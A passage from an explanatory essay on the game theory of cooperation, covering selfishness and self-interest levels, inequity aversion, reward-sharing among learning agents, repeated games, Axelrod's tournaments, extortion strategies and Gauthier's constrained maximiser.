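A selfishness level of 2 guarantees that mutual cooperation is *an* equilibrium, but it need not be the only one. In this game, with α = 2, a player gets 15 from either choice against a cooperator, and against a defector it gets 10 by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so defection is never better. If mutual defection paid 2.5 points each instead of 1, the selfishness level would still be 2, since it depends only on the temptation to leave mutual cooperation. But a player facing a defector would now get 12.5 by defecting and 10 by cooperating, so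 two players who expected each other to defect would both do so.

Roesch, Leonardos and Du (2024), in *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas*, give the general condition for two-player games in which a lone cooperator gets 0. At the selfishness level, mutual defection remains an equilibrium if each player gets more from it than a player gains by exploiting a cooperator instead of cooperating. That gain is 2 points here. When the condition holds, the game is a stag hunt, in which each player likes no outcome better than mutual cooperation but is better off defecting if the other defects.

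Another possible measure is the smallest α at which *every* equilibrium gives the highest total. Apt and Schäfer considered this and found it unhelpful, because the answer is often infinite even when the players' interests coincide. In their example, two players each get 1 if both choose A and 0 otherwise. Both choosing B is an equilibrium, because neither player can gain by switching alone, however much it cares about the other.

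### Sharing payoffs by contract

An agent need not care about anyone to act as if it did. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, imagine villagers who log a common forest and agree to hand over part of their wood to one another. Each villager then keeps only part of what it gains by overlogging and has a stake in its neighbours' future harvests. If every agent keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the other n − 1, agent i ends with

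$$r'_i = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j.$$

The self-interest level of the game is the largest s at which everyone prefers to cooperate, whatever the others do. With two players, the formula is the same as for an agent's weights, so the self-interest level of our game is 0.6. At that level, a lone defector gets 5 points, hands over 2 and keeps 3, which is what it would have had by cooperating. Willis and colleagues calculate a self-interest level of 0.75 for a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0.

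The two game measures have opposite scales, so a high selfishness level means that the players need a lot of concern for each other, while a high self-interest level means that they need little. They also set different standards, as one stag hunt in the same paper shows. Each player gets 4 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The selfishness level is 0 because mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium. The self-interest level is only 2/3 because cooperating with a defector has to be worthwhile too.

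The contract works for narrowly self-interested agents if someone can enforce it, the agents value the reward equally, and they want to sign. In our prisoner's dilemma, both players want to sign because doing so raises each player's payoff from 1 to 3. Willis and colleagues point out that this reasoning can fail in the game of chicken, where a player's best reply to a defector is to cooperate. In their version, a player who expects the other to back down can get 4 without a contract but only 3 with one.

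Dividing the shared reward equally can also make players give away more than they need to. In their example, three players form a ring, and each either gains 1 by defecting or gives 3 to the next player by cooperating. If everyone shares equally, each player can keep only 3/5 of its reward. But a player only needs to influence the one player whose choice affects it, so it can give that player a quarter of its reward and keep three quarters. They call this larger figure the general self-interest level. It stays at 3/4 however many players join the ring, while the equal-sharing figure falls to 1/4 with ten players.

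### Disliking inequality

The formulas so far give another agent's point the same value whether that agent is rich or poor. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, propose that some people dislike unequal outcomes, especially those in which they come off worse. For two players, the utility is

$$U_i = x_i - a\,\max(x_j - x_i,\,0) - b\,\max(x_i - x_j,\,0).$$

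Here a measures how much player i dislikes being behind, and b measures how much it dislikes being ahead. (The paper uses α and β, but α has another meaning above.) A player with b = 0.5 who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. A player with a = 4 who is behind will give up a dollar if this costs the other player $1.25. Fehr and Schmidt assume that a ≥ b and 0 ≤ b < 1, because at b = 1 people would throw money away just to reduce their lead.

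Mutual cooperation leaves the players equal, so each has a utility of 3. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 points and leads by 5, for a utility of 5 − 5b, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when b is at least 0.4. But a player who cooperates with a defector gets 0 points and trails by 5, for a utility of −5a, while mutual defection gives a utility of 1. No amount of inequity aversion makes a player cooperate with a defector, so mutual defection is always an equilibrium. The result is close to Sen's assurance ranking.

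When a player is ahead, the formula can be rearranged as (1 − b)x + by. This is the first formula with s = 1 − b, so the threshold of 0.4 for b is equivalent to the earlier threshold of 0.6 for s. The player is generous in this case, but when the same player is behind, the formula becomes (1 + a)x − ay, and the player's envy amounts to spite because the other's payoff has a negative weight.

This lets us tell the two kinds of agent apart. An agent with s = 0.7 defects against cooperators and cooperates with defectors, while an inequity-averse agent with b = 0.5 does the opposite. If we measured only how often each cooperated, we might give them the same score.

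### Ten players

In the public goods game with ten players and a multiplier of 2, a player who contributes its unit gets back 0.2, so it loses 0.8. The other nine gain 0.2 each, or 1.8 in total.

With more than two players, we have to choose how to apply the weight of 1 − s to the others. If we divide it among them, as in the contract, a player contributes when 1.8(1 − s)/9 is at least 0.8s, so s can be at most 0.2. If we give each of them the full 1 − s, as researchers do with the "selfishness factor" of agents that gather food in Sugarscape, a simulated landscape, a player contributes when 1.8(1 − s) is at least 0.8s, so s can be as high as about 0.69.

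The two thresholds describe the same agent, one that values its own payoff 2.25 times as much as any one other player's. We call this agent 0.2 selfish if we divide the remaining weight among the other players, and 0.69 selfish if we don't. A score of 0.5, however, describes a different agent on each scale. On the undivided scale, the agent values everyone's payoff equally and contributes its unit, but on the divided scale it values its own payoff as much as the other nine players' combined and keeps the unit. We therefore learn little from a report that agents cooperated "at a selfishness of 0.5" unless we know which scale the researchers used.

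Apt and Schäfer give a formula for the selfishness level of this game. With n players and a multiplier k between 1 and n, it is

$$\alpha = \frac{1-k/n}{k-1},$$

which is 0.8 for our example. The conversion (1 + α)/(1 + 2α) then gives 0.69 again.

With k fixed at 2, the selfishness level is 0 for two players and rises towards 1 as the group grows, since each player gets back less of what it contributes. In another game from the same paper, the level falls as the group grows, from 1 with two players to 1/17 with ten. Each cooperator in that game gives up 1 unit of payoff to give every other player 2, so a larger group gains more from each act of cooperation. Whether larger groups need their members to be less selfish depends on whether the members divide a fixed benefit or each receive one.

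Inequity-averse players can sustain full contribution only if they strongly dislike being ahead. With several players, Fehr and Schmidt average the gaps between a player and each of the others. If all ten contribute, each gets 2 units. If one holds back, it gets 2.8 while the others get 1.8, and its one-unit lead reduces its utility to 2.8 − b. Full contribution is therefore an equilibrium only if b is at least 0.8 for everyone. Universal free-riding is also an equilibrium, because a lone contributor would lose money and fall behind everyone else.

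The cooperative equilibrium is also fragile. Fehr and Schmidt say that a single selfish player can sometimes lead all the rest to contribute nothing, and this happens in our game. Suppose that one player always free-rides and that some of the others contribute. The smallest contributor among them gains 0.8 for each unit it cuts from its contribution, and proportionally less for a fraction of a unit. It loses at most 8b/9 from moving ahead of at most eight others, but gains at least a/9 from closing part of the gap with the free-rider. Since a is at least as large as b, the net loss from inequality is at most 7b/9, which is less than 0.8 for any b below 1. The smallest contributor therefore always wants to contribute less, so the only equilibrium is for nobody to contribute. Players with a fixed weight below 0.2 on the divided scale would still contribute despite the free-rider.

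A game can have an infinite selfishness level even if a moderate α brings the players close to the best possible outcome. In Apt and Schäfer's version of the tragedy of the commons, each player takes some fraction of a shared resource, and its payoff is that fraction multiplied by one minus the total taken. The group does best when the players take half the resource in total. From there, a player who takes slightly more gains in proportion to the extra amount, while the group's loss is proportional to the square of that amount and so is much smaller. No finite α removes the temptation entirely, so the players always overuse the resource and the selfishness level is infinite. When ten players all behave alike with α = 0, they take 91% of the resource and get 33% of the best possible total payoff. With α = 1 they take 65% and get 92%, and with α = 10 they get 99.8%.

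### Estimating the level with learning agents

Nobody can write down a payoff for every combination of strategies in a game that lasts thousands of steps. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) therefore estimate the self-interest level by experiment in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*. In a Markov game, the players' actions change the state of the world from step to step. The agents in their experiments are neural networks that learn by trial and error to increase their reward.

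To give the agents every chance to become selfish, they first trained one agent alone, then added others until the environment was full, with each agent keeping all its own reward. They then lowered s in stages and trained the agents for 9,000 episodes of 2,000 steps at each stage, repeating the process from five random starting points. Their estimate is the largest s at which the average total reward is not significantly worse than the best average they found.

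In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples, which regrow faster in patches that still have plenty. A patch stripped bare never recovers. Before any sharing, groups of two to four agents maintained the patches, but groups of five to seven collapsed, meaning they ate all the apples. The seven agents collected an average of 295 apples in total with s at 0.33, and 540 with s at 0.29. Willis and colleagues put the self-interest level between these two values of s.

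In Clean Up, seven agents pick apples that grow only if somebody cleans a polluted river. The agents averaged 4,173 apples at s = 0.29 and 4,613 at s = 0.25, and the estimate lies between these two values of s. After training with shared rewards, one agent cleaned full-time and picked no apples, so its only reward was its share of what the others picked.

The Clean Up figure depends on the threshold for statistical significance. The researchers counted a result as worse if its p-value was below 0.1, and the p-value for s = 0.29 was 0.06. With the more usual threshold of 0.05, their method would have given a level between 0.29 and 0.33, the same as for Commons Harvest. There were only five starting points, so I would not give much weight to the difference between the two environments.

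They also trained agents that had previously been alone and had no selfish habits towards others. These agents learned to cooperate even with s slightly above the estimated level, although more slowly. The estimate therefore indicates how much sharing is enough for a selfish group to start cooperating, which may be more than a new group needs.

Their third environment, Externality Mushrooms, turned out not to be a social dilemma by their definition. Five agents can eat red mushrooms, which reward only the eater, or green ones, which give a larger reward that all five share. Of two other kinds, one rewards only the other agents and one destroys red mushrooms. Sharing rewards did not help, and total welfare was highest when one agent defected. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones also benefits later, when its neighbours eat the new ones. Even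 a narrowly self-interested agent does better by eating green mushrooms, if it can learn to look that far ahead.

We can put the two environments on the same scales as the small games by converting the lower end of each estimated range with the formulas above. The table shows the results.

| Game | Weight on own payoff relative to each other agent's | s, with the rest divided | s, with 1 − s for each other agent | Equivalent α |
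|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (5, 3, 1, 0) | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 2 |
| Public goods, n = 10, k = 2 | 2.25 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.8 |
| Commons Harvest, 7 agents | 2.5 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Clean Up, 7 agents | 2 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 1 |

Of the four games, the prisoner's dilemma requires each player to care the most about any one other player, even though it seems by far the easiest on the divided scale alone. In the larger groups, an agent can care less about each of the others because there are more of them to benefit.

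Roesch and colleagues instead extended the selfishness level to two-player dilemmas that unfold over time. They look for critical states, where the choice between a cooperative and a selfish policy has the payoff structure of a social dilemma. They calculate the selfishness level at each critical state, using the rewards the players can expect from then on, and take the highest as the level of the whole game. If a game contained one critical state like our prisoner's dilemma, with a level of 2, and many like the version with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, with a level of 0.5, its selfishness level would be 2. This measure is cautious because a single opportunity for serious exploitation can determine the result.

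They describe the extension as a first step, and their experiments do not really test it. Calculating the level for versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest was too complex, so they set α by hand. Total welfare improved noticeably at α = 100, which is an s of 0.502 on the undivided scale, so each agent was pursuing almost exactly the group's total reward. The longer version of the paper, *Selfishness Level Induces Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, calls the experiments exploratory. The experiments show that agents do better as a group when they learn to value the group's reward, but not how little concern for the group would have been enough.

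### What the numbers leave out

An agent that is fond of its partner and an agent that has signed a contract may both behave as if s were 0.5. The selfishness level and the self-interest level cannot distinguish these two cases and were not meant to. Willis and colleagues say that their approach does not rely on altruism.

Rules cause a similar problem, because a weight can represent what Sen calls sympathy but not what he calls commitment. If Row cooperates only because it promised to, an observer who infers its weights from its choices will conclude that s is at most 0.6 and expect Row to be kind even in games where it has made no promise.

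None of the four formulas handles spite well. Weights between 0 and 1 exclude it, as does an α that cannot be negative. Letting s exceed 1 would put a negative weight on the other player's payoff, but the game measures give the least concern for others that produces cooperation, so such values would never arise. Fehr and Schmidt's model allows a player to harm somebody who is ahead. They believe some people also enjoy being ahead, but leave them out of the model because including them would barely change its predictions for the experiments they study.

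The formula also does not account for intentions. The payoffs are the same whether Column leaves Row with nothing by accident or on purpose, although most people would react differently. In Matthew Rabin's earlier model (1993), people reward kind intentions and punish hostile ones. Fehr and Schmidt agreed that intentions matter but left them out because Rabin's model covered only two-player games and was much harder to apply. Their simpler formula has proved easy to reuse, and *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) extended it to learning agents.

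We also have to decide whom an agent compares itself with or cares about. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people in a laboratory compare themselves with the other participants, which is reasonable for strangers who arrive as equals. But a fisher may care a great deal about the crews from her own harbour and not at all about foreign ones. A single s would average over this difference, which could determine whether the fish survive.

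Finally, a far-sighted agent, like the trader who keeps bargains to get future business, can look less selfish than it is. If Row cooperates for this reason, its s is 1, but someone who analysed its choice as a single round would estimate s at 0.6 or below. Willis and colleagues note that the self-interest level stays the same if the players repeat the game a known number of times, because cooperating in the last round can't bring later benefits and the players can reason backwards from there. If they don't know which round will be the last, they can't reason backwards from it.

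## When does narrow self-interest defeat cooperation, and when does it support it?

The usual argument that selfish agents cannot cooperate has three premises:

1. Each agent cares only about its own payoff.
2. The agents meet once, or a number of times that they all know in advance.
3. Nothing can force them to keep an agreement.

If all three conditions hold in a social dilemma, cooperation breaks down. We call this "collapse", which on a shared pasture also means that the herdsmen exhaust the grass. Agents are narrowly self-interested unless we say otherwise. The examples are again the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the public goods game with ten players and a multiplier of 2. The calculations are ours unless we credit a source.

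When players meet only once, self-interest defeats cooperation in both games because defection is the dominant strategy, earning each player more whatever the others do. Players may promise each other to cooperate, but a promise that nobody enforces does not change their payoffs.

Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), starts with people who have no government. Strength doesn't make any of them safe, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by a secret plot or by joining with others. Large numbers don't make them safe either. Hobbes argues that when people all follow their own wants and opinions, they get in each other's way, and a few attackers who agree among themselves can defeat them. His remedy is a civil power strong enough to make people keep their agreements, which he says in the chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature* become valid only once such a power exists. Not all of the trouble he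 describes is a prisoner's dilemma, because his people also disagree about how best to use their strength, and that could happen even if they cared a great deal for each other.

The best-known modern version is about cattle. According to Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the Oxford economist William Forster Lloyd asked in 1832 why the animals on common land were so "puny and stunted". He answered that a herdsman who adds an animal to a full pasture gets the whole gain, while all the herdsmen share the loss. Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) made the argument famous. Suppose ten herdsmen share a pasture, and an extra animal earns its owner 1 unit but costs each of the ten 0.2 units in lost grass. The owner gains a net 0.8 units, but the group as a whole loses 1. This is our public goods game, in which a herdsman contributes by leaving the extra animal at home.

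Hardin allowed that such a pasture might work well enough for centuries, as long as war, poaching and disease kept the herds small. Herdsmen who share a pasture for that long meet repeatedly, so we can't explain their failure to cooperate by assuming they meet only once. In his story, cooperation fails because the pasture is "open to all", so newcomers can use any grass the regular users save. Elinor Ostrom later studied commons whose users kept outsiders out and enforced rules on one another.

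### Counting back from the last round

Suppose that Row and Column know they will play exactly ten rounds. In the tenth, neither can be rewarded or punished later, so both defect. In the ninth, both know that they will defect in the tenth whatever happens now, so they have no reason to cooperate. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Each player ends with 10 points instead of the 30 they would have earned by cooperating throughout. This argument is called backward induction, and it also applies if they know they will play exactly a thousand rounds.

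The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a game in which backward induction leads to an even odder result. Two players take turns removing one or two dollar bills from a stack, and the game ends as soon as somebody takes two. With a hundred bills, they could get $50 each by always taking one. But according to backward induction, the first player should take two immediately and abandon the other 98. Real people rarely do this. They also play long prisoner's dilemmas of known length much as they play those of unknown length, except in the last few rounds.

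The philosopher Gregory Kavka pointed out that the argument can start even if the players know only an upper limit on the number of rounds. A shopkeeper who makes at most one sale a second and lives less than a thousand years cannot serve the same customer more than a trillion times. If both know this, they should apparently reason back from the trillionth sale and cheat each other today. But the argument works only if both believe that, at the trillionth sale, they would still reason this way and expect each other to do the same. It is hard to see why they would believe this after a trillion honest sales.

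In 1982 the economists David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed that a small doubt about the other player can make cooperation rational for most of a long game, even when both players know when it will end. In a simplified version, everyone knows that Row is selfish, but Row thinks there is a 1% chance that Column is committed to cooperating until Row defects and defecting from then on. Otherwise, Column is selfish too. Let n be the number of rounds left, including the current one.

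If Row defects now, it gets at most 5 points, and then both players defect until the end, so its total is at most n + 4. It could instead cooperate until Column defects. Against a committed Column, this earns 3n points. Against a selfish Column, the worst case is that Column defects immediately, so that Row gets nothing now and 1 point in each later round, or n − 1 in all. Row can therefore expect at least

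$$0.01 \times 3n + 0.99 \times (n-1),$$

which is more than n + 4 whenever at least 250 rounds remain. A selfish Column waits too, because by defecting early it would reveal its type and give up many rounds at 3 points. In a game of 1,000 rounds, both cooperate for at least the first 750. If Row thought the chance was 10%, it would not defect first while 25 or more rounds remained. In either case, the number of rounds at the end in which they may defect does not grow with the length of the game.

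So the argument that cooperation breaks down in repeated meetings holds only if the players are also certain of each other's selfishness and rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even this certainty may not be enough. If Row is sure that Column is rational, but thinks Column may believe that Row doubts it, Row may still have reason to cooperate.

### When the players expect to meet again

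Now suppose there is no known last round. After each round, the players meet again with probability δ. (Equivalently, δ can be a discount factor, so that a point in the next round is worth δ points now.) Each player cooperates until somebody defects, and then defects forever. Game theorists call this strategy Grim.

If both players follow it, each expects a total of

$$3 + 3\delta + 3\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{3}{1-\delta}.$$

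A player who defects now gets 5 points, followed by 1 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \;\geq\; 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad\text{that is, if } \delta \geq 0.5.$$

This condition is easy to meet, since at δ = 0.5 the players expect only two rounds in total. The threat is also credible. Once one player is going to defect for ever, the other does best by defecting too, so carrying out the punishment is in a selfish agent's interest.

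No punishment can be harsher than this, because a player can always get at least 1 point a round by defecting. So if δ is below 0.5, no strategy can make two selfish players cooperate in every round. If δ is at least 0.25, they can still sustain a less good arrangement in which they take turns exploiting each other, with one getting 5 in the odd rounds and the other in the even rounds.

In the public goods game, a player who keeps its unit while the others contribute gets 2.8 instead of 2 once, and then 1 a round after the others stop contributing. It gains 0.8 now and loses 1 in every later round, so it contributes if δ/(1 − δ) is at least 0.8, which means that δ must be at least about 0.44. The 0.8 is also the selfishness level of this game. In a single round, the players would need that much concern for the group's total to contribute, and in the repeated game they can have no concern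 for it at all if the future matters to them in the same proportion. (The two numbers agree for any public goods game of this kind, but not for the prisoner's dilemma.)

Players who cooperate for this reason still want only their own points, so this is far-sighted self-interest. It may explain why people are more courteous in a village than in a big city and tip better in a restaurant near home. It also makes the cooperation conditional, since a trader who keeps bargains only to get future business has no reason to keep the last one.

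### Many equilibria

Cooperation is now possible, but it is far from certain. If each player expects the other to always defect, always defecting is the best reply, however patient they both are. Two agents who would cooperate under Grim can therefore earn 1 point a round forever, even though each is playing its best reply to the other.

The folk theorem shows that if the players value the future enough, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium, as long as it gives each of them more, on average, than they could guarantee themselves alone. In our game, that guarantee is 1 point a round. In equilibrium, the players could cooperate in every round, in 40% of rounds, or in none.

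Some of these equilibria are very unequal. Suppose that Column always cooperates, Row cooperates only every second round, and any deviation leads to permanent defection. Row averages 4 points per round and Column 1.5. If δ is at least about 0.84, Column accepts this, because 1.5 points per round is better than the 1 it would get under permanent defection. The folk theorem gives no reason to expect the equal arrangement rather than this one.

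With δ at 0.9, Grim is worth trying if the chance of meeting another Grim player is above 1 in 17, or about 6%. Against a Grim player, playing Grim earns a total of 30 points, while always defecting earns 14. Against a permanent defector, playing Grim earns only 1 point less than always defecting.

In a group of ten, a player needs much more confidence in each of the others to contribute. If even one player refuses to contribute at the start, all the Grim players stop, so a contributor needs all nine others to be willing. If each player's willingness is independent of the rest, each must be more than 76% likely to be willing. In a group of a hundred, the threshold is about 98%.

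### Mistakes, hidden defectors and people who leave

The calculations above assume nobody defects by accident. Suppose each player means to cooperate but defects by mistake 1% of the time. Under Grim, one mistake ends cooperation for good. With two players, the first mistake comes in about the fiftieth round on average. With ten players it comes in about the tenth, and with a hundred it usually comes in the first or second.

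A more forgiving strategy is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It can recover from a defection if the partner goes back to cooperating, but a single mistake causes lasting trouble between two tit-for-tat players. If Row defects by mistake, Column defects in the next round, Row copies this in the round after, and they keep alternating defections until another mistake changes the pattern. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two such players with any error rate below one half eventually average 2.25 points a round, the same as if they chose their moves by tossing coins. Generous tit for tat avoids most of this loss by sometimes ignoring a defection. In 1985, Per Molander calculated how often it can do so before less generous strategies can exploit it. For our payoffs, the limit is one defection in three.

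The players may also not find out who defected, or that anyone did. If they can see the exact size of the common pool, they can still stop contributing whenever it falls short, although this punishes nine contributors along with the free-rider. If harvests vary with the weather, they may not notice a missing unit. Suppose they notice a defection only half the time and never raise a false alarm. The free-rider still gains 0.8 but is only half as likely to suffer the later loss, so δ has to be at least 0.62 instead of 0.44. If they notice one defection in ten, δ must be at least 0.89.

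Free-riding goes unnoticed more often in large groups, because one missing unit in a thousand is easy to overlook. Group size alone matters little if everyone can see all contributions and nobody makes mistakes. With the multiplier fixed at 2, the discount factor δ needed for full contribution rises from 0.44 with ten players towards 0.5 as the group grows, without ever exceeding 0.5.

An agent that is about to leave the group has a δ of 0, whatever the other members' δ is. If only the agent knows it is leaving, it defects once and the others lose one round's benefit. If everyone knows the date, they can reason backwards from it and defect in the earlier rounds too. Cooperation is even harder to sustain if agents can leave whenever they like and join strangers who have not heard of them. A defector who finds a new cooperator every round gets 5 points each time and is never punished, so no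 value of δ makes it cooperate. To prevent this, groups would need to know a newcomer's record or make newcomers earn their trust.

### Axelrod's tournaments

The theory predicts which strategies can be in equilibrium with each other, but not which will do well against a mix of unfamiliar strategies. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod tested this by inviting people to submit computer programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random, and Axelrod ranked each by its own average score. Tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won the first tournament, which had 14 entries. It won again in the second, against a field of 63 programs submitted by people who had seen the earlier results.

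Axelrod thought that tit for tat did well because it is never the first to defect, retaliates quickly, forgives, does not try to beat its partner, and is easy to understand. His results persuaded many people that a selfish agent should cooperate but not let others exploit it. The setting favoured this approach. The second tournament's rules gave each move a 0.35% chance of being the last, so δ was above 0.99, and players never made the wrong move by accident.

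Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the original programs and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63% of the runs, and a more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen won 31%, so Axelrod's single run could easily have produced a different winner. The program that came second in 1980 fell to twelfth, perhaps because Axelrod ran a version of it that differed from the surviving code. The average cooperation rate was high, at 75%. Many entrants already knew that tit for tat had won the first tournament and had written programs that would cooperate with it.

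When Knight and colleagues made 1% of moves go wrong, the average cooperation rate fell to 65% and tit for tat lost its lead. The new winner cooperated slightly less than the average program. In a tournament of 272 programs where no moves went wrong, computer-trained strategies took most of the top places. They cooperated with each other but took advantage of weaker programs, and no program from 1980 finished higher than sixteenth. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) reports thousands of tournaments with 195 strategies, none of which did well in every kind of tournament. The tournaments are good evidence that agents pursuing their own score can do well by cooperating, but weak evidence for any particular way of cooperating.

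### Extortion

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that some simple strategies can force an unfair share out of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which most researchers had for decades assumed was impossible. Such a strategy, called an extortioner, chooses its probability of cooperating based only on the result of the last round. With the right probabilities, it can guarantee that its long-run average score exceeds 1 point by a fixed multiple of its partner's excess over 1 point. Tit for tat is the fair case, in which the multiple is 1.

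For a multiple of 3, one such extortioner cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after its partner has exploited it, 7/26 after it has exploited its partner, and 0 after mutual defection. The partner does best by always cooperating. The extortioner then cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 on average, so it gets about 3.73 points a round and the partner gets about 1.91. An extortioner that uses a higher multiple can get closer to 4.33, but its partner's score then falls towards 1, which leaves the partner almost no reason to cooperate.

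A partner that only adjusts its play to raise its own score will end up giving in to the extortioner, but one that understands what is happening can refuse to cooperate, lowering both scores in the hope that the extortioner will settle for less. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Refusing is useless if the extortioner has fixed its strategy and stopped paying attention.

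Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, had 60 students play 60 rounds each against a computer program, without telling them what they were playing against. Some programs were extortioners, and others were generous, giving the student a similar incentive to cooperate but never coming out ahead. The extortioners beat their human partners on average, as the theory predicts, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortioners. Students cooperated in 68% of rounds with generous programs and 34% with extortioners. By cooperating less, students gave up some of their own money and cost the strong extortioners about 2.6 times as much.

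These students were probably not narrowly self-interested, since more than half of all participants said that equality influenced their decisions. Hilbe and colleagues also considered whether the students had not had time to learn that cooperating would earn them more, but this would not explain why students learned faster with generous programs. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) reported the opposite result. An earlier version of that paper, *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015), suggested that lack of time to learn might explain the difference.

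Extortion also seems to depend on the players' positions. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, when replacement was allowed, players with more power than their partners earned 27.1 cents on average if they extorted and 22.1 if they did not. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, extortion paid only with a €10 bonus for outcompeting the partner. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that people tried to get more than their partners and succeeded where extortion was part of an equilibrium. Elsewhere, their attempts only made cooperation break down.

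Refusing to give in can work against an extortioner that is still learning. *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023) describes "unbending" players, who never stop insisting on fairness. A partner that adjusts its play for its own gain is led to play fairly too. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (Chen, Geng and colleagues, 2024) reports that such players also prevent extortioners from taking over a simulated population. So whether extortion succeeds depends largely on which player is less willing to change.

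### The Foole and the constrained maximiser

Hobbes imagined an objector, the Foole, who says that justice does not exist and that it is reasonable for people to break agreements when keeping them is not in their interest. Hobbes replied that a group that offers protection would accept people who think this way only by mistake, and that they would be unwise to count on such mistakes. This appeal to far-sighted self-interest gives the Foole a good reason to be careful, but no reason to keep an agreement that he can break in secret or when he will not deal with the others again.

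The philosopher David Gauthier tried to give a stronger answer in 1986 by comparing two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always does what will earn it the most points, given what it expects others to do. A constrained maximiser cooperates with partners it expects to cooperate, even when it could gain by exploiting them, and defects against the rest. If all agents can see each other's dispositions, constrained maximisers cooperate with each other and get 3 points each, while a straightforward maximiser gets 1 point with any partner. An agent that cares only about its own points should therefore prefer to be a constrained maximiser, even for a single meeting.

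People are not fully transparent, so suppose that a constrained maximiser judges each partner correctly with probability r. It expects 1 + 3r − r² points against another constrained maximiser, because either may mistake the other for a defector, and r points against a straightforward maximiser. A straightforward maximiser expects 5 − 4r points against a constrained maximiser, which sometimes mistakes it for a cooperator, and 1 point against another straightforward maximiser. The table shows how good constrained maximisers' judgement must be for them to do better than straightforward maximisers.

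| Share of agents that are constrained maximisers | Accuracy they need |
|---|---|
| Nearly all | 63% |
| Half | 68% |
| One in ten | 86% |
| One in a hundred | 98% |

If people can judge each other's dispositions no better than a coin toss, straightforward maximisers do better than constrained maximisers in any mixture of the two. Gauthier's reply to the Foole therefore works best in a society where most people are already trustworthy and fairly good at recognising each other. But the Foole also has the most to gain there by learning to look trustworthy, and each Foole who succeeds makes everyone else less accurate at judging who is trustworthy.

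Computer programs may be able to do better than people here, since one program can sometimes read another. The philosopher Peter Danielson wrote programs for a prisoner's dilemma in which each player could inspect and run its opponent's code. Two programs that are each designed to predict what the other will do and then do the opposite may run for ever without choosing a move. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Danielson found a workable approximation of a constrained maximiser, which cooperated with copies of itself and with unconditional cooperators and defected against defectors. His other successful program, a "reciprocal cooperator", also cooperated with its copies but exploited unconditional cooperators, scoring 5 points instead of 3. A purely self-interested agent would presumably prefer to be a reciprocal cooperator, which suggests that cooperation achieved this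 way offers little protection to anyone who cannot retaliate.

A constrained maximiser may value only its own points, and may have adopted its disposition only to get more of them. But when it expects its partner to cooperate, it turns down 2 extra points and gets nothing in return later. In Sen's terms, its welfare and its goal are still narrowly self-interested, but it gives up self-goal choice. A straightforward maximiser would like to have this disposition while its partner is assessing it, then drop it just before moving. A program that cannot rewrite itself cannot do this, so for that program the premise that nothing enforces agreements is false.

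A constrained maximiser and a merely far-sighted agent behave differently in the last round of a ten-round game. Suppose each has cooperated for nine rounds with a partner it correctly expects to cooperate again. The far-sighted agent defects in the tenth round and gets 5 points, while the constrained maximiser cooperates and gets 3.

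## Do agents that care about others survive competition with selfish ones?

In that tenth round, the far-sighted agent finishes 2 points ahead of the constrained maximiser. A lead like this matters much more if agents with more points have more offspring, because higher-scoring kinds of agent then become more common. So we also have to ask which kinds survive over many generations.

Biologists who study this question define selfishness in terms of offspring, regardless of motive. "Collapse" here means a breakdown of cooperation, except in one theory where it means that animals eat all their food and die out. The small calculations are ours unless we credit a source.

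### Selfishness counted in offspring

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton classified social acts by their effects on the actor and the recipient. An individual gains from an act that raises its lifetime number of offspring and loses from one that lowers it.

| | Recipient gains | Recipient loses |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor gains** | Mutual benefit | Selfishness |
| **Actor loses** | Altruism | Spite |

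Hamilton supplied three of the names. *Social semantics* (West, Griffin and Gardner, 2007) proposed "mutual benefit" for the fourth, because biologists called it "cooperation" or "mutualism", words they also used for other things.

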